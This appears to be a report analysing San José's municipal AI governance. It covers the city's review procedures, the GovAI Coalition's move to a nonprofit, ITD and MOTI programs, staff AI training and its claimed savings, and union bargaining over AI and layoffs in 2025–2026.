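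What the cameras are meant to detect is also somewhat unclear. Dorsey's (2025) local television report, *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions sees positive results*, described lived-in vehicles as a target, along with potholes and illegal dumping. The protocol mentions abandoned vehicles but not lived-in ones. A map of lived-in vehicles would show where some homeless people sleep, although spotting a vehicle is less invasive than identifying its occupant. The city had already rejected a vendor's plan to track homeless people with cameras. If the city wants to find lived-in vehicles, it should add that use to the protocol and consult the public about it.

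### What the public can see

After the city approves an AI system, the handbook requires the Digital Privacy Office to add it to the public inventory. The office should also publish the department's impact assessment and the vendor's FactSheet. Residents can then read a company's own account of where its product fails, though publication may also make companies less candid. An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned vendors that the city might publish their answers.

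In its NIST self-assessment, the city described the inventory as a list of approved systems that affect the public. That definition excludes rejected proposals and probably most of the AI that staff use only internally. Some internal tools, such as software that helps decide whom the city hires, can still matter a great deal to people.

San Francisco's inventory has a similar gap, because it excludes systems used only for internal administration or cybersecurity. But San Francisco's Administrative Code requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions about each system, according to the city's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. San José's requirement is in a handbook that ITD maintains and can rewrite.

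### The data policy and the April 2026 vote

Tawfik and Maguire signed another policy on June 3, 2025. The City of San José's *Data Governance Policy* (2025) created a board with a senior member from each department. The CIO chairs the board, which advises the city manager. Each department must also name people to be responsible for its data, manage it and maintain the systems that hold it. The board's working groups are to provide guidelines on how AI could use city data. This work could improve AI systems as well as control them, because a model that relies on inconsistent records will make avoidable mistakes.

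In April 2026 the San José City Council voted unanimously to authorize the city manager to turn the GovAI Coalition into a nonprofit. This was the only AI item on the council's April 7 agenda, as reproduced in tldrgov's *City Council* (2026), and Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* mentions no change to the city's own AI rules. StateScoop, citing a LinkedIn post by Tawfik, described the decision more broadly that month, reporting that city officials had approved "an updated policy framework" for AI and data.

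The confusion may have come from the resolution. Ryan Macasero of The Mercury News reported that it called for at least six coalition committees, on subjects including data governance and procurement. Those committees would work for the coalition and wouldn't set rules for San José's departments.

The vote almost certainly left the AI Policy unchanged. The version on the city's website still has only its 2024 date and signatures. The agenda alone isn't enough to confirm this, since Tawfik and Maguire could have revised the policy without a council vote.

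### Who reviews ITD's own projects

The main weakness in these rules is that ITD both promotes and reviews AI. In October 2025 the city announced in *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform* (2025) that it would seek bids for a generative AI platform for its employees, and it listed ITD's spokesperson as the first contact. The privacy office, which reviews AI, also encourages its use by offering to help departments "do the best with Generative AI".

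The protocol for the road safety pilot names the CIO as the project's owner. The privacy officer works in the CIO's department, as did the staff who published the status report. To stop the pilot, the privacy officer would have had to overrule the CIO, who heads the department. The 2020 privacy policy had the city manager designate the privacy officer, but the 2024 AI Policy gives that task to the CIO.

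The city has several safeguards. Finance asks vendors about AI, the city attorney's office reviews AI policies, the task force advises, and residents can comment on projects at any time. The privacy officer has also rejected proposals, but all four published rejections were of offers from outside vendors. The published list is incomplete, so the office may also have turned down projects that ITD wanted, but no example is public.

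The council is the strongest check, as it was for the license plate readers, but the CIO decides whether reviews of most AI systems go to a council committee.

Keeping the reviewers in ITD makes sense because they understand the systems and hear about new ones early. San José is not unusual in this. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), based on interviews with city employees, found three cities where IT staff ran AI reviews outside the formal purchasing process. Such reviews can cover free and cheap tools that purchasing staff would never see. A separate office would also cost money that San José doesn't have.

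A cheaper fix would be to have someone outside ITD review only the department's own higher-risk projects. The city auditor seems the best choice, since the auditor answers to the council and has criticized the city's technology projects. MOTI would be a poor choice because it, like ITD, promotes AI.

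## The GovAI Coalition and the mayor's AI program

San José's privacy staff rely on vendors to explain how their AI products work, and a company can easily dismiss a single city's questions. The GovAI Coalition grew out of that problem. In 2023, Mayor Matt Mahan's first year in office, the city was asking companies about privacy and their use of data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies joined the coalition's first video call that November.

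The coalition published its first templates in March 2024. By August 2025 it had 850 agencies and 2,500 individual members. By April 2026 it had more than 900 agencies and 3,000 members, including some in Canada, the United Kingdom and Spain.

These numbers don't measure how many agencies use the coalition's work. Joining takes little more than registering, and companies and academics can join too. In slides from August 2025, the GovAI Coalition (2025) counted more than 50 completed AI FactSheets and more than 50 examples of AI in government. It put the number of shared contracts at more than 100 on one slide and more than 50 on another. Either number is small compared with 850 agencies, but many agencies can use the same contract.

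### How a small agency uses the templates

Besides the FactSheet, the coalition offers a model AI policy, a handbook of procedures, a standard vendor agreement and a plan for responding when an AI system goes wrong. It also publishes guides to buying generative AI and measuring its results, and a database of about 26,900 translations in 15 languages, which nine agencies contributed.

Under the coalition's guide, a small town that wants software to summarize public meetings first chooses people to handle cybersecurity, legal questions, purchasing and technology. One employee also volunteers as the "AI Expert", who doesn't need to know much about AI at the start. The same person can fill several of these roles, which helps a town with few staff.

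The town then adapts the model policy. It decides which uses of AI it would never accept, checks that no department is already using AI in those ways, and adds them to the list of prohibited uses. When it is ready to buy, it asks the vendor for a FactSheet and uses the vendor agreement to set its terms.

A company might ignore such requests from one town. But if hundreds of agencies ask for the same form, the company can fill it in once and reuse it, and it could lose many customers by refusing. The town also doesn't have to work out which questions to ask. It may be able to skip much of the negotiation too, because the coalition runs an AI Contract Hub with Pavilion, a public purchasing website. The hub includes cooperative agreements, which let one agency buy on terms that another has already negotiated.

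This leverage has limits. Agencies don't have to use the templates, and a large company whose product a city badly needs can probably still insist on its own contract. The coalition can get a small town an answer, but someone there still has to judge whether the answer is good.

### Why the council made it a nonprofit

For its first two years, the coalition depended on volunteers and on San José, whose staff ran its daily operations. San José's CIO, Khaled Tawfik, chaired the board. Jonathan Behnke, San Diego's CIO and a board member, told San José Spotlight that a nonprofit could hire staff with more time for the work. According to a city memo, some foundations wanted to donate but were reluctant while the coalition remained a government project.

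The council voted unanimously on April 7, 2026 to turn the GovAI Coalition into an independent nonprofit. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation was to pay for the change, at no extra cost to the city's general fund. *City of San Jose*, the foundation's record of grants to the city, dates the award to 2025 and lists its purpose as "core support" for the coalition, so the foundation may not have intended the money only for the conversion.

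Tawfik expected the coalition to get federal tax-exempt status in about nine months, around early January 2027. Until then it would work under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that can receive and manage money on its behalf.

San José gave up much of its formal control. Government officials will still make up the board, but they will serve as individuals, and no city will have a reserved seat. Stephen Caines, then chief innovation officer, told Government Technology that San José would "continue to lead and shape" the coalition. It may well do so, since Tawfik was to remain chair through the transition and the city hosts the annual summit. But a later board could choose a chair from elsewhere, and San José's council could not overrule it.

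The new organization also plans to earn money from paid events, training and corporate sponsorship, according to Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*. Sponsorship is the riskiest of these because one of the coalition's stated aims is to hold vendors accountable, and AI vendors are among its most likely sponsors. Even without pressure from a sponsor, staff who need its money might hesitate to add a difficult question to the FactSheet. A board of government officials offers some protection if its members are willing to lose a sponsor.

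The coalition has since become a project of the Hopewell Fund, its fiscal sponsor, and begun looking for its first executive director, according to *GovAI Coalition Looks to Fill New Top Leadership Spot* (Industry Insider — California). As of early December 2026, there is no sign that it has filled the job or received its tax-exempt status. It planned to give an update at its San José summit on December 9–11, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026).

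### What ITD did and what MOTI did

ITD did most of the work on the coalition and on AI inside the city government. MOTI worked more with residents, startups and technology companies.

| Work | ITD | MOTI |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition | Tawfik chaired the board | Supported and promoted it |
| AI training for city staff | Helped train employees | Promoted staff training |
| Generative AI platform | Led the search for a vendor | No clear role |
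| Object detection pilot | Owned the project | Helped develop it with companies and staff |
| Public AI classes | No clear role | Worked with AI companies, the library and San José State University |
| Startup incentives | No clear role | Counted the AI Incentive Program among its key initiatives |
| City budget | Submitted its own requests | Helped lead the process from 2023 |

MOTI's role in the coalition is easy to overstate. The City of San José, in its May 2026 notice for Caines's replacement, described that role as "supporting" the coalition, while Caines's biography at Results for America, his new employer, lists the coalition among the programs he designed and expanded. MOTI's support still had some value, as did the mayor's. Mahan spoke in favor of the nonprofit plan before the council voted, and he had appeared at the coalition's first summit in 2024.

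MOTI's own programs reached people whom ITD's rules don't cover. AI For All offered residents free classes that the city developed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies know their products well but also want people to use them, so it would be worth checking how much time the classes spend on AI's mistakes, privacy and when not to use AI. MOTI also worked with the public library and San José State on an AI center at the Martin Luther King Jr. Library.

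The startup incentive, by contrast, was meant to attract AI companies and help them grow in San José. Its success would depend on whether the companies stayed and hired people, and whether they would have done so without the city's help. The job notices for MOTI mention the program but give no information on these outcomes.

### Stephen Caines and the budget

Caines was a lawyer who had worked on technology policy at Legal Services of Greater Miami. He then spent two years at CodeX, Stanford's center for legal technology, studying how governments and police use facial recognition and surveillance. He worked for San José for about five years, under Sam Liccardo and Mahan, so he probably arrived in 2021. His biography also credits him with designing and expanding the Digital Inclusion Fund, which the city had announced about three years before that.

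Under Mahan, he led MOTI and was the mayor's budget director. According to his biography on Mahan's website, he was the lead author of the March and June budget messages and oversaw departments' proposals. As lead author, he could help decide whether a technology project got funding.

The budget work also left less time for innovation, since a team of three had to deal with the entire city budget, including police and parks. The city later seems to have wanted less overlap between budget and innovation work. In October 2025 it advertised for a deputy who would support the budget process only "in a limited capacity", and the later notice for Caines's post didn't mention the budget process.

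Caines left around June 2026 and now works with new cities at What Works Cities.

### Staff training and the hours it saves

San José has one city employee for every 111 residents, compared with one for every 69 in Oakland, according to state figures in Industry Insider — California's *San Jose Pushes Staff AI Training to Do More With Less*. City leaders see AI as a way to maintain services without hiring many more people.

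The city and San José State created a course in which employees with no AI experience set up their own chatbots for particular tasks. Graduates then train their colleagues. By the summer of 2026 the city had trained 1,000 employees, and it wants to reach 2,500 by June 2027.

In October 2025, the city began seeking a generative AI platform for all 7,000 employees. It wanted a secure system that they could use to build assistants, summarize contracts, draft reports, analyze data and write software, with tools simple enough for people who can't program. In April 2026, San José Spotlight still described the city as searching for a platform, and it is unclear which company, if any, has won the contract.

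The city's main evidence for the training is its own claim, made in a press release, that each assistant saves staff at least 100 hours a year. It is unclear how the city counted the hours. Employees may have estimated how long a task used to take, which is easy to get wrong. A fair count would subtract the time staff spend checking the AI's facts, a step city rules require.

A hundred hours is about 5 percent of a full-time work year. If each of the 1,000 trained employees had built one assistant that saved 100 hours, the total would be 100,000 hours, about what 48 full-time employees work in a year. Mahan estimated "tens of thousands of hours". Either amount would help a short-staffed city, but it is less than 1 percent of the hours its 7,000 employees work in a year.

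Mahan also said AI had helped keep fire trucks stocked and sped up responses to 311 requests. These claims should be easier to test, because the city can compare its response times before and after introducing a tool. It would also need to account for other changes, such as extra cleanup crews.

Buses reportedly run 20 percent faster where AI gives them priority at traffic lights, but it is unclear who measured this, on which routes, or whether the figure covers whole trips. The City of San José listed "bus route optimization" as a transportation department project when it announced the platform search, so neither ITD nor MOTI should get the main credit for the city's work on buses.

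### What the unions wanted

In March 2026, AFSCME Local 101, which represents about 3,400 city employees, asked for a say in how the city uses AI. John Tucker, a senior representative, told San José Spotlight that mistakes were likely when managers imposed technology without asking the people who do the work. He was especially worried about call centers, where a chatbot's errors can create more work for human staff. A city official replied that employees didn't have to use AI and that the city was taking a responsible approach.

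A second union, IFPTE Local 21, submitted detailed terms on March 19 in *Proposal #16* (2026). The text names AFSCME as the union, so the two unions probably worked from the same draft. Two months later, the City of San José's *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026) offered much less.

| Issue | Union proposal, March 19 | City offer, May 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | None solely because of AI | Consider retraining and reassignment first |
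| New technology | 180 days' notice, with talks finished before the city seeks bids or starts a pilot | A yearly meeting with ITD's director or a deputy |
| Oversight | A joint committee to review systems, with union, city and community members | Regular meetings with human resources about jobs at risk |
| Hiring, promotion, discipline and evaluation | AI can't be the only deciding factor | The same |

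The two sides agreed on the last point, and the city offered to add that rule to its AI Policy once all its unions accepted it. But this was the easiest concession to make, because a manager who follows an AI system's ranking every time could still claim that it wasn't the only factor.

The notice period would have changed much more. The city planned to invite bids for its AI platform on October 17, 2025. The unions' terms would have required it to notify them by April 20 and finish the talks before inviting bids. The proposal also covered "digital workflow automation platforms", which could include a lot of ordinary office software. City managers had good reason to worry about delays, because San José already buys technology slowly. But a yearly meeting doesn't give workers much influence, because the city could choose and install a system between meetings.

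The unions also wanted an annual notice of how the city monitors employees and protects their data. The city had reportedly faced criticism that February for being slow to tell workers about a data breach, though it is unclear whether this influenced the proposal.

Some of these ideas had precedents. Pennsylvania agreed in 2025 to set up a board that would include state employees and review the government's use of generative AI. Santa Clara County, which includes San José, ordered a study of AI in its departments after county workers raised similar concerns.

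### Mahan's assurances and the October deal

Jobs also came up at the April council meeting on the coalition. Councilmember Peter Ortiz wanted protections against bias and harm to workers, citing technology companies that were shrinking the teams that had built their AI tools. Mahan, who was running for governor with strong support from technology executives, replied that AI tools should not be "deployed as a labor replacement". That summer he said city workers "will not be displaced by machines".

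The city's offer in May was weaker than either statement, because it promised only to consider other options before a layoff. The difference matters because a union can enforce a contract, while a future mayor and city manager wouldn't have to keep Mahan's word. He will leave office by the end of 2028.

San José closed part of its 2026–27 budget gap by eliminating mostly vacant positions. Even under a ban on layoffs, it could shrink its workforce further by using AI to avoid filling vacancies. The unions tried to prevent this by asking the city not to use AI in ways that could replace future union positions. That would have been hard to enforce because someone would have had to prove that the city would otherwise have hired a person.

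Mediation failed in July, and the two unions held a strike vote in August. Pay was a major issue. The city offered raises of 3 percent a year for three years, while the unions wanted 4, 4.5 and 5.5 percent, according to KQED's *San José Strike Vote This Week Could Set Up a Major Work Stoppage* (2026). Guarantees against AI downsizing were also still a "key sticking point" in September, according to San José Spotlight's *South Bay coalition wants to protect workers from tech* (2026).

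In October, the city reached a tentative three-year deal with the two unions, which together represent as many as 4,500 workers. The deal included the 3 percent raises, a one-time 1 percent bonus and safeguards on the use of AI, according to KQED's *San José Averts Strike With Tentative Labor Deal*. Officials expected the council to approve it by the end of the month. It is unclear whether the safeguards include a ban on layoffs caused by AI or stay close to what the city offered in May.
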